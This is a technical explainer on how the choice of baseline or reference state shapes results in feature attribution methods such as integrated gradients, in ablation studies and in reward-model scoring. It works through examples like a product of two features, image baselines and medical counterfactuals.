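# Baselines and reference points in feature attribution, ablation and reward models

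## What a baseline is and why these methods need one

A baseline is a reference state that a method measures differences from. It may be an all-black image, an internal signal held at zero, or a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Many methods for explaining a trained model rely on one, and so do some methods for training language models on human judgements. (Papers also use "baseline" in an unrelated sense, to mean a rival method in an experiment.) Someone has to choose the reference state, and two reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

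These methods treat a model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a number f(x). The features might be the brightness values of pixels, or a patient's age and blood pressure. When a model chooses among many classes, such as breeds of dog, f(x) is the score of one class.

Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its share of the model's output on one input. A doctor could use such scores to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions, one per feature, to the prediction at an input x relative to a baseline input x′.

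Ablation measures how much a neural network's performance depends on one of its internal components, which can be anything from a single neuron to a whole layer. The numbers a component passes on are its activation. To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model with that activation swapped for another value, called the replacement value, and records how performance changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure performance as a loss and define a component's importance as the ablated model's loss minus the full model's loss, so a larger difference means a more important component.

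A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score, converting "human or AI preference signals into scalar rewards" (*Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, 2026). Developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. In the usual method for training the reward model, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model scores two responses to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

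### The common form

Attribution, ablation and reward scoring have little in common as engineering, but the quantity of interest has the same shape in each:

quantity in the actual state − quantity in the reference state

| Method | Quantity | Actual state | Reference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | model output f | the input x | the baseline input x′ |
| Ablation | performance on a task | the full model | the model with one component's activation replaced |
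| Reward model | score of a response | the response in question | another response to the same prompt |

Li and Janson subtract in the opposite order, because a loss rises as performance falls. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) recommends the practice in the last row, which is to subtract a reference response's score from the score of the response being evaluated. The evaluated response counts as good if a judge would prefer it to the reference.

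Sundararajan and colleagues justify measuring attribution as a difference by appealing to how people assign blame. When we blame a cause for an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause, and the baseline models that absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, find the same reasoning in 26 explanation methods, all of which simulate removing features and observe the effect. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing two cases that agree in everything but one circumstance. Applying Mill's rule requires both cases, and for a neural network someone usually has to construct the second one.

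### Filling the gap

In game theory, the second case is already defined, because a cooperative game assigns a worth to every coalition, that is, to every subset of the players. If three partners run a business, the game's definition includes what any two of them would earn without the third, and what nobody at all would earn (by convention, zero). Shapley values use these worths to divide the worth of the whole group among its members. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that missingness is well defined for players in a game but much less so for the features of a model. A function of three arguments, for example, has no value at (x₁, blank, x₃).

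Covert and colleagues formalize missing features with a second function, F, which takes an input and a set S of features that count as present. F must not depend on the features outside S, and it must equal the original model f when every feature is present. Infinitely many functions satisfy both conditions for the same f, so the model alone does not determine what its output would be without a feature, and a convention is needed. Some methods set absent features to zero or to a default such as grey. Others average the output over values drawn from a reference distribution. Training a separate model for every subset of features avoids made-up values, but twenty features would require more than a million models, and these would not be the model one wanted to explain.

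A method's absent state is the value it substitutes for a missing feature, and this is normally also a valid value for that feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar among its features. Suppose the model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Setting the feature to zero then represents a patient with fatally low blood sugar, rather than one whose reading is unavailable.

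Images raise the same difficulty. A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so nobody can leave a hole in a picture for it to ignore. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. When they blacked out square patches of photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently responding more to the pattern of black squares than to the rest of the photograph. The masked pictures were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on.

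Most networks need a filler for whatever is removed from the input, but some do not. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could remove a region by dropping its tokens. The transformer they tested tended to keep its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. Words are also easy to delete from a sentence. But even a clean deletion leaves a reference state with content of its own. Deleting "not" from "not a good film", for example, leaves a review with the opposite verdict.

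The situation is similar inside a network, since later layers compute with whatever numbers reach them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that the zero point is arbitrary, even though zero may look like the natural way to switch a component off. If a component's activation always lies between 4 and 6, for example, zero is an extreme value. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs keeps the model closer to its usual condition, but this removes only the information that varies between inputs and leaves in place whatever the component contributes to every input. "Without the component" therefore means something different under the two replacements.

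Reward models need a reference for another reason. The model can score a response without one, but the scale has no fixed zero. Wang and colleagues note that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 7 may therefore belong to the worst response to one prompt, while a score of 2 belongs to the best response to another. The preference data give meaning only to differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt.

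### Completeness and the constant function

A short proof shows that an attribution method cannot divide up the output f(x) without a reference x′ if it is to have two properties that many researchers want.

The first property is completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If φᵢ is the attribution of feature i,

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

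Completeness matters most when the model's output is used as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. A customer could reasonably expect the listed contributions to account for the whole difference in price.

The second is sensitivity. If changing a feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features take, then that feature's attribution is zero on every input. (Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b). Their Sensitivity(a) is a separate condition, which covers an input and a baseline that differ in one feature and produce different outputs.)

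Without a baseline, completeness would require the attributions to add up to f(x) alone. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that no method can satisfy both sensitivity and this version of completeness.

1. Take a number c other than zero, and let f be the function that returns c for every input.
2. No feature has any effect on f. By sensitivity every attribution is zero, and so is their sum.
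3. By completeness without a baseline, the sum is f(x), which is c.
4. Hence c = 0, which contradicts the choice of c.

If a broken credit model returns 0.7 for every applicant, neither income nor age affects the output, so both should get zero attribution. Without a baseline, however, the attributions would have to add up to 0.7. With one, they have to add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline, which is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 whichever baseline is used.

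The same problem arises in ordinary models, because they can contain constants. Let g be any model, and let h be the same model with 0.7 added to every output. Most axiomatic treatments also require linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. By sensitivity, the added constant contributes nothing, so g and h receive identical attributions on every input. Without a baseline, these attributions would have to add up to both models' outputs, which differ by 0.7.

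Each way around the result has a drawback. A popular one is to write the output as an offset φ₀ plus the attributions, and let the offset absorb the constant. But in the general form that Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, φ₀ is the output at the baseline, so this only moves the reference to the other side of the equation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions nearly add up to f(x) and a reader can ignore x′. This is good advice when such an input exists, but the broken credit model has none.

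Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive, so they keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions. In their example with two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, the attribution of the first feature is the average output when x₁ stays fixed and x₂ varies evenly over its range. The attribution of the second feature is the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. For a model that always returns 0.7, this method gives both features an attribution of 0.7, although neither affects the output. Averaging over evenly spread values of the other feature is also a choice of reference, though a less conspicuous one.

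So a method that keeps both properties must have a baseline. The proof doesn't show which baseline is right, because any choice of x′ removes the contradiction.

### A product of two features

When the output depends on one feature only, completeness and sensitivity settle everything except the baseline: that feature receives the whole difference f(x) − f(x′), as Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove. Matters get more interesting once two features interact, and the simplest case is a product:

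f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, at the input (2, 3).

A bill for 2 hours of work at a rate of 3 per hour is 2 × 3 = 6. With the function and input fixed, the total to be explained still depends on the baseline. From the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0, the total is 6 − 0 = 6. From (1, 1), where the output is 1, it is 6 − 1 = 5. From (3, 3), where the output is 9, it is 6 − 9 = −3, and the task is now to explain why the bill is so low.

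Whether the choice of baseline matters depends on how the resulting number is used. Some changes of baseline alter only a constant that later cancels, while others alter a ranking, a sign or the behaviour of a model trained on the result. Suppose a second bill is for 1 hour at a rate of 4, with an output of 4. The two bills' totals are 6 and 4 from (0, 0), and 5 and 3 from (1, 1). The first bill exceeds the second by 2 either way, because moving the baseline to (1, 1) lowers both totals by 1.

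The choice of baseline can change how a total is divided between the features even when the total stays the same. Sarpong and Commey work through the same product at the input (1, 1) using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from baseline to input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because x₁ already has its final value and only x₂ changes. The total is 1 in both cases, but the features are tied only with the first baseline.

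When a researcher compares the effects of ablating two components, the full model's performance cancels out because both effects are measured against it. The replacement value can still affect the comparison, because it acts through the rest of the network and can disturb one component's successors far more than another's. In a reward model, adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between those scores unchanged. But Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to the added amount. A developer who applies such a transformation before training has to decide where zero lies, and that choice can change how the trained model behaves.

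## Integrated gradients with a single baseline

A simple way to score a feature is to change it slightly and measure how much the output changes. The gradient provides this information for every feature at once, because ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes and the others stay fixed. Early attribution methods used this derivative at the input as the score, or multiplied it by the feature's value.

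Such scores go wrong under saturation, which means that the output has already levelled off by the time the features reach their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At the input x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit, although raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

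Image classifiers saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network, for a series of pictures between a baseline and a photograph. The score of the correct class rises early in the series and then hardly changes. Brightening a few pixels in an already clear photograph of a goldfinch, for example, barely changes the goldfinch score.

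### The formula

Integrated gradients collects gradients all the way from the baseline to the input, including the stretch where the output is still changing. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

1. The number α runs from 0 to 1, and the point x′ + α(x − x′) travels in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this point is the photograph at a fraction α of its full brightness.
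2. Each point on the line has its own gradient with respect to feature i.
3. The integral is the average of these gradients over the line.
4. Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the distance the feature has travelled, turns an average rate of change into an amount of change.

In the one-input network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages ½. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

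Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, call the distance travelled the Delta and the averaged gradient the cumulated gradients. The baseline affects both because it determines how far each feature travels and the points where the gradients are computed.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the gradient for feature i. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′), and each feature's term integrates to its attribution.

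In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Completeness then provides a check on the approximation. With five steps, the one-input network has gradients 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 at the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Their average is 0.4, which is multiplied by the input's change of 2 to give an attribution of 0.8, below the true total of 1. With 25 steps, the attribution is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of attributions within 5% of the correct total, and they advise adding steps when the error is larger. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly non-linear. The check detects only poor approximation, since every baseline passes with enough steps, and it can miss errors in two features that cancel in the sum.

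### The product by hand

We can work through the bill from the previous section, x₁ · x₂ for 2 hours at a rate of 3, by hand. Its gradient with respect to the hours is the rate, and its gradient with respect to the rate is the hours.

From the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α):

- Hours: the rate averages 1.5 along the line and the hours rise by 2, so the attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
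- Rate: the hours average 1 and the rate rises by 3, so the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3.

From the baseline (1, 1), the points are (1 + α, 1 + 2α):

- Hours: the rate averages 2 and the hours rise by 1, so the attribution is 1 × 2 = 2.
- Rate: the hours average 1.5 and the rate rises by 2, so the attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

The tie at (3, 3) has become a ranking, (2, 3), with the rate ahead. Two more baselines, worked out in the same way, change the result further:

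| Baseline (hours, rate) | Output at the baseline | Attribution of hours | Attribution of rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| (3, 3) | 9 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The baseline (0, 2) describes someone who has not started work but already has a rate of 2. With this baseline, integrated gradients attributes most of the bill to the hours. The bill is zero at both (0, 2) and (0, 0), so we can't choose between them by following the advice to pick a baseline with an output near zero.

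The straight-line path is also a choice. A different path from (0, 0) could raise the hours to 2 first and then raise the rate to 3. The output would stay at 0 while the hours rose, so the rate would get all 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and gives equal attributions to interchangeable features with equal values. They also argued that only this path satisfies the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from different sets of axioms. These arguments all take the baseline as given, so they don't determine which baseline to use.

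### Features that equal their baseline

In the last row of the table, the rate gets an attribution of zero. It is 3 in both the input and the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, and so is the product, however large the gradient is. Yet the bill depends on the rate, and would be 2 instead of 6 if the rate were 1. A zero attribution therefore means only that the feature contributes nothing to the difference from this baseline, and the model may still use the feature.

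For a given average gradient, a feature's attribution is proportional to its distance from the baseline, so values close to the baseline get little. With a black baseline and brightness running from 0 to 1, a white pixel at 1 gets ten times the attribution of a dark pixel at 0.1 if both have the same average gradient.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows the consequence for a photograph of a killer whale that Inception V4 classified correctly. With a black baseline, the attributions left out the black parts of the whale. If the baseline is another colour, the attributions leave out the parts of the image that match that colour instead.

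The article's blood-sugar example illustrates the same point. If a patient's blood sugar is zero and the model correctly predicts a high risk, a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of zero because the baseline has the same fatal reading. The attributions can only explain why the patient's risk differs from that of someone whose blood sugar is just as low.

According to the article, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this behaviour, which is central to what a baseline means. A feature at its baseline value counts as missing, and a missing feature should get no credit. This argument is good when the baseline value represents absence. It is much weaker for blood sugar, and for the whale, where black is the animal's colour as well as the absence of light.

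### Five baselines for photographs

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to have an output near zero and to contain no signal, so that whatever appears in the attributions comes from the input. An output near zero isn't enough because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant could include artefacts of the altered microscope. They consider both a black image and an image of random noise suitable, though black tends to give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is the natural limit as words become less important.

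*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares the black image with four alternative baselines. Each represents missing features differently, and the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ biases attributions toward pixels that differ more from the baseline.

| Baseline | How to make it | What stands for absence | Effect on the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | set every pixel to the minimum | darkness | bright pixels gain, black pixels get zero |
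| Blurred | replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | lack of fine detail | edges and texture gain, smooth areas lose |
| Uniform noise | draw each pixel at random from the valid range | any value, all equally likely | pixels that happen to match their draw drop out |
| Gaussian noise | add a random amount to each pixel of the photograph | a random disturbance of the same picture | pixels with a small disturbance drop out |
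| Maximum distance | move each pixel to the farther end of the range | the opposite extreme | very dark and very bright pixels gain over mid-grey |

The maximum-distance baseline addresses the problem in the killer whale example. Every pixel differs from its baseline value by at least half the brightness range, so none gets zero attribution merely because of its colour. But the baseline is a crude negative of the photograph that still shows the whale's outline, so attributions relative to it no longer measure the effect of having information compared with having none.

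A blurred baseline fits the everyday idea of missing visual information better, since we cannot make things out in a badly blurred photograph. But a clear blue sky looks almost the same after blurring. Its pixels barely change between the baseline and the image, so they get little credit even if the network relies on the blue to recognise an aeroplane.

With Gaussian noise, the baseline pixel is x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the random amount, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is −εᵢ. If the gradient keeps the same sign along the path, the sign of the attribution depends on the draw. A small amount of noise leaves the object recognisable, so there is hardly any difference in output to explain. Gaussian noise with a large variance, truncated to the valid range, approaches uniform noise. Averaging over many draws removes much of the speckle from both kinds of noise, but takes more computation.

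The baseline also determines the intermediate images, which are darkened copies of the photograph if the baseline is black and noisy copies if it is noise. Few of these resemble the network's training images. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, raise the same concern about weather and climate models, where a straight line between two realistic states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

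### The input-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions depend on something that doesn't affect the model's predictions. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images whose pixel values they scaled between 0 and 1. Then they built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

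The second network needs no training. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its list of weights and b is a constant, the bias. If every input moves by m, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the move exactly:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

Everything after that is identical, so both networks make the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy, and have the same gradients at corresponding inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should then be the same too, a property they call input invariance.

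A network with one pixel shows what can go wrong. Let f₁(x) = 2x, and let the pixel be 0.5, so the output is 1. After the shift the pixel is −0.5, and the corrected network is f₂(x) = 2x + 2, which also gives 1. With a baseline of zero:

- original network: (0.5 − 0) × 2 = 1
- shifted network: (−0.5 − 0) × 2 = −1

The same pixel with the same prediction now gets a negative attribution. Completeness holds both times. For the shifted network, the prediction is 1 and the output at zero is 2, so the attribution is 1 − 2 = −1. The sign changed because zero represents black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one.

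On MNIST, the zero baseline failed in this way and produced different heatmaps for the two networks. The black image produced the same heatmaps for both, because Kindermans and colleagues filled it with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which shifts from 0 to −1 with the data. In the one-pixel case, the calculation becomes (−0.5 − (−1)) × 2 = 1, as before.

The black baseline fails when the added value varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added the same picture of a checkered box to every digit and again corrected the biases. The baseline was still a flat image, because every pixel was set to the lowest value in the dataset. The difference between input and baseline therefore included the checks, which appeared in the heatmap. In another version, they added a pattern based on a hand-drawn cat, keeping the added values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible.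 The cat appeared in the heatmap for the digit with both the zero and the black baseline.

If the baseline moves by the same m as the input, integrated gradients gives the same attributions, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the gradients match along the whole line. The integral is therefore sound, and the problem lies in rules that define a baseline by its pixel values instead of by what it depicts. The average training image, computed separately for each pixel, also moves by m, whatever picture is added, so it leaves the attributions unchanged. So does Gaussian noise around the input, if one keeps the same draw and does not clip extreme values. A blurred copy of the input works when m shifts every pixel by the same amount, but not when m is the checkered box, because blurring smears the checks.

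Kindermans and colleagues point out that normalising the data to undo their particular shift would have fixed many of the methods, but they do not regard this as a systematic solution. Normalising can also change what a baseline means without anyone noticing. Higgs and colleagues studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. In the original coordinates, the default baseline of all zeros is a state that the system never visits. Once a researcher has subtracted the mean from each variable, the same baseline is the average state.

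### Comparisons in applications

The effect of the baseline varies a great deal between studies. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports one of the larger effects, on 500 photographs and the image classifier ResNet18. It uses DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution, where higher is better. Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score of plain integrated gradients, from 0.156 with a zero baseline to 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The spread also depends on the path. Scores for the paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail, varied by only 0.032 across the same three baselines.

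A study of another variant, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), tried twelve baselines on two image models. Baselines of a single constant colour scored within 8.4% of one another on two measures of how well the attributions located the object. No baseline was consistently best on stability. Changing the baseline from zero to the average colour lowered one measure of instability from 1.60 to 1.41 on one model but raised it from 1.07 to 2.74 on the other. A baseline that does well on one network may therefore be a poor default for another.

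The choice of baseline seems to matter less for text. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, average, padding and mask baselines and found that the results depended only weakly on which was used. It used the zero baseline, partly because the model's output there was reliably low, with 300 integration steps.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, also found broad agreement. They trained networks to detect depression from the electrical brain recordings (EEG) of 140 people, half of them patients, and applied integrated gradients with 100 steps to 4,000 test samples. In the methods section, they describe two baselines, a signal of zeros and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, but in the results they say they compared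 zero with "subject-specific local baselines". Whichever description is correct, the rankings of the 19 electrodes agreed closely across all five rounds of training and testing, and they call the main patterns reasonably stable.

That is weaker evidence of robustness than it may appear. Šarčević and Frid had normalised each electrode's signal to a mean of zero, so the zero baseline was the average signal, and their Gaussian noise would have varied around the same average. They also took absolute values and averaged them over time, over each person's recordings and over the rounds. With baselines centred on the same value and so much averaging, the results were unlikely to differ much.

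A heart recording (ECG) of all zeros matches no state of a living heart. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) instead uses a person's resting ECG as the baseline, since cardiologists also judge a recording by how it differs from a normal or resting one. The paper's network recognised seven activities, from sitting to running, in recordings of 54 people. Two recordings rarely start at the same point in the heartbeat, so subtracting one from the other would produce differences unrelated to exercise. The method therefore shifts the resting recording by up to one heartbeat to the position where it best matches the other recording.

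With this baseline, the highest attributions fell around the P and T waves, the small bumps before and after the tall spike of each heartbeat. The spike got little attribution, and Getnet and colleagues say this is because exercise alters it least. The formula leads to the same result, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero where the active and resting traces coincide. They give no figures for a zero baseline, but with one, xᵢ − x′ᵢ would have been largest at the peak of the spike, which lies farthest from zero.

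## Averaged, counterfactual and neutral baselines for integrated gradients

A resting ECG makes a good baseline because it comes from the same person as the recording being explained. Most inputs have no such matched baseline. One remedy is to average the attributions from many baselines.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this average expected gradients. They draw the baselines from a reference distribution D, for which they use the training data:

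EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ].

Here E is the average over random draws of a baseline x′ from D and a number α between 0 and 1. Averaging over α is equivalent to taking the integral in integrated gradients, so the formula gives integrated gradients averaged over the baselines. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over D.

To estimate it, a computer repeats three steps:

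1. Draw a training example x′ and a random α.
2. Compute the gradient at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x, and multiply each component by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
3. Add the result to a running average.

Erion and colleagues wanted attributions that took little enough compute to use during training, for example to penalise an image network whose attributions differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. They found that one draw per example was enough, because the errors average out over many training steps. Explaining a single prediction takes many draws, because there are no training steps to average over. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that averaging over baselines converges more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of draws, since the draws have to cover the baselines as well as the path.

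As an example of the averaging, suppose a bill is x₁ · x₂, for x₁ = 2 hours at an hourly rate of x₂ = 3, and D contains two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (2, 2).

- From (0, 0), the attributions of hours and rate are (3, 3), as before.
- From (2, 2), the hours do not change and get 0. The rate rises by 1 while the hours stay at 2, so it gets 2.
- The average is (1.5, 2.5).

The mean of the two baselines is (1, 1), which gave attributions of (2, 3) earlier. These sum to 5, while the averaged attributions sum to 4. The totals differ because the baselines' outputs, 0 and 4, average 2, but the output at their mean is 1. In a linear model the two procedures would agree.

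A small sample can be far off. For example, one draw per baseline might give α = 0.2 on the line from (0, 0) and α = 0.5 on the line from (2, 2). The estimates are then (1.2, 1.2) and (0, 2). Their average is (0.6, 1.6), which sums to 2.2 instead of 4.

A feature that matches a single baseline gets no credit, and averaging over many baselines reduces this problem. A black pixel on the killer whale can now receive credit, because it matches some training photographs but differs from most. But in a linear model with weight wᵢ on feature i, the expected-gradients attribution is wᵢ times the feature's difference from its mean, so a feature at its average value still gets zero.

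Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test counts wins and ignores margins, which were often around 2% (3.731 against 3.667 on one benchmark).

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses whether choosing a distribution only postpones the problem of choosing a baseline. It justifies using the training data on the grounds that supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. For the blood-sugar model, this replaces a reading of zero, which would be fatal, with readings from real patients. But baselines drawn from intensive-care records and from screening records would give different attributions for the same patient and model.

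In *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that expected gradients counts good and bad baselines equally. They compute an attribution from each baseline, mask the top-ranked features, and count how many they must mask before the model's score falls to a set fraction of its original value. A baseline whose attribution requires masking 10 features gets twice the weight of one that requires masking 20. They report improvements of 10–35% over expected gradients on their main metrics. But they mask features by setting them "to zero or a neutral value", so the weights still depend on a single arbitrary reference.

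### Background events and opposite classes

Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, trained a network on simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider to recognise those that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks. Background events, which come from known processes described by the Standard Model of particle physics, look similar and are far more common. They are a natural reference distribution because physicists searching for a new particle already have to ask how a signal event differs from the background, and simulations supply as many background events as the explanation needs.

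The zero vector is a poor baseline in this field. Some features can never be zero, and others, such as an angle that runs from −π to π, have a definite meaning at zero. An event with every feature at zero generally doesn't correspond to any physical object.

Bardhan and colleagues compared the zero baseline with 200 background events, about 20 from each of ten processes, and averaged the attributions over 5,000 signal events. Total transverse momentum ranked first with every baseline, as one would expect for heavy particles. With the zero baseline, two other features they expected to matter, the lepton momentum and the missing energy, fell outside the top five. They then retrained networks on only each ranking's top k features. The background baselines gave higher accuracy until k reached about 15, and accuracy levelled off at around 12 features for all baselines. This is good evidence that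 the background baselines select useful features, but weaker evidence about what the original network used, because each retrained network can use its features differently.

We must still choose how much weight to give each background process. With equal weights, the masses of reconstructed jets (sprays of particles) ranked among the top five features, although they hardly separate signal from background. Weighting each process by how often it occurs moved them much lower. Accuracy after retraining was only slightly better with these weights.

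In cancer diagnosis, software cuts a digital slide of tissue into patches and converts each patch into an embedding. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, found the usual baselines unsatisfactory because a vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning as an embedding, the dataset mean is skewed towards the more common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. For a slide with a tumour, they instead draw the baseline from tumour-free slides.

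They also change the method to divide up the squared distance between the model's scores at the current point and at the baseline, instead of the score itself. With a single score, a rise of 2 and a fall of 2 would both give a total of 4, so the total no longer shows the direction of the change. Their evaluation starts with patches from the opposite class and swaps in patches from the slide in order of attribution. The baseline also comes from the opposite class, so the test may favour it.

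With an opposite-class baseline, the explanation depends on which class is chosen for contrast. For example, a model that distinguishes three kinds of kidney tumour may use one feature to tell the first from the second and another to tell the first from the third. This dependence is fine if a doctor wants to know why the model chose one diagnosis over a particular alternative, but if nobody has an alternative in mind, choosing the contrast class is as arbitrary as choosing a baseline colour.

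### Generated counterfactuals

A scan from a different, healthy person differs from a patient's scan in anatomy as well as disease. A better baseline would be the same patient's scan without the disease. This counterfactual scan rarely exists, so a generative model has to make it.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines two standards for a baseline x′. Let C be the classifier's score for a disease.

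- **Basic missingness:** C(x′) ≈ 0, so the baseline contains no evidence of the disease as far as the classifier is concerned.
- **Semantic missingness:** C(x′) ≈ 0, x′ is a plausible medical input, and the distance between x′ and x is small.

The stricter standard matters most when the sign of a disease is a missing signal. Manometry records pressure along the gullet, and absent contractions appear as low values. A baseline of zeros nearly matches those values, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is almost zero where the disease is.

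Geiger and colleagues generate counterfactuals in two ways. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the scan into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier sees a healthy scan, and expands it again. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it under the instruction to produce a healthy one, without consulting the classifier. They measured the share of attribution that fell outside the diseased region marked in each image, where lower is better:

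| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 50 training images, averaged attributions | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy images, averaged attributions | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual from the VAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Baselines made from other people's healthy scans did little better than a random sample of training images, so most of the gain came from matching the individual patient. The classifier also contributed something. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between scan and counterfactual as the explanation, 87–97% of it fell outside the marked regions, while with the best baselines 60–85% of the attribution still fell outside.

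The explanation now depends on the generator. With the same classifier in each comparison, the VAE did better on manometry and the diffusion model did better on chest X-rays, where the VAE did slightly worse than simple blurring.

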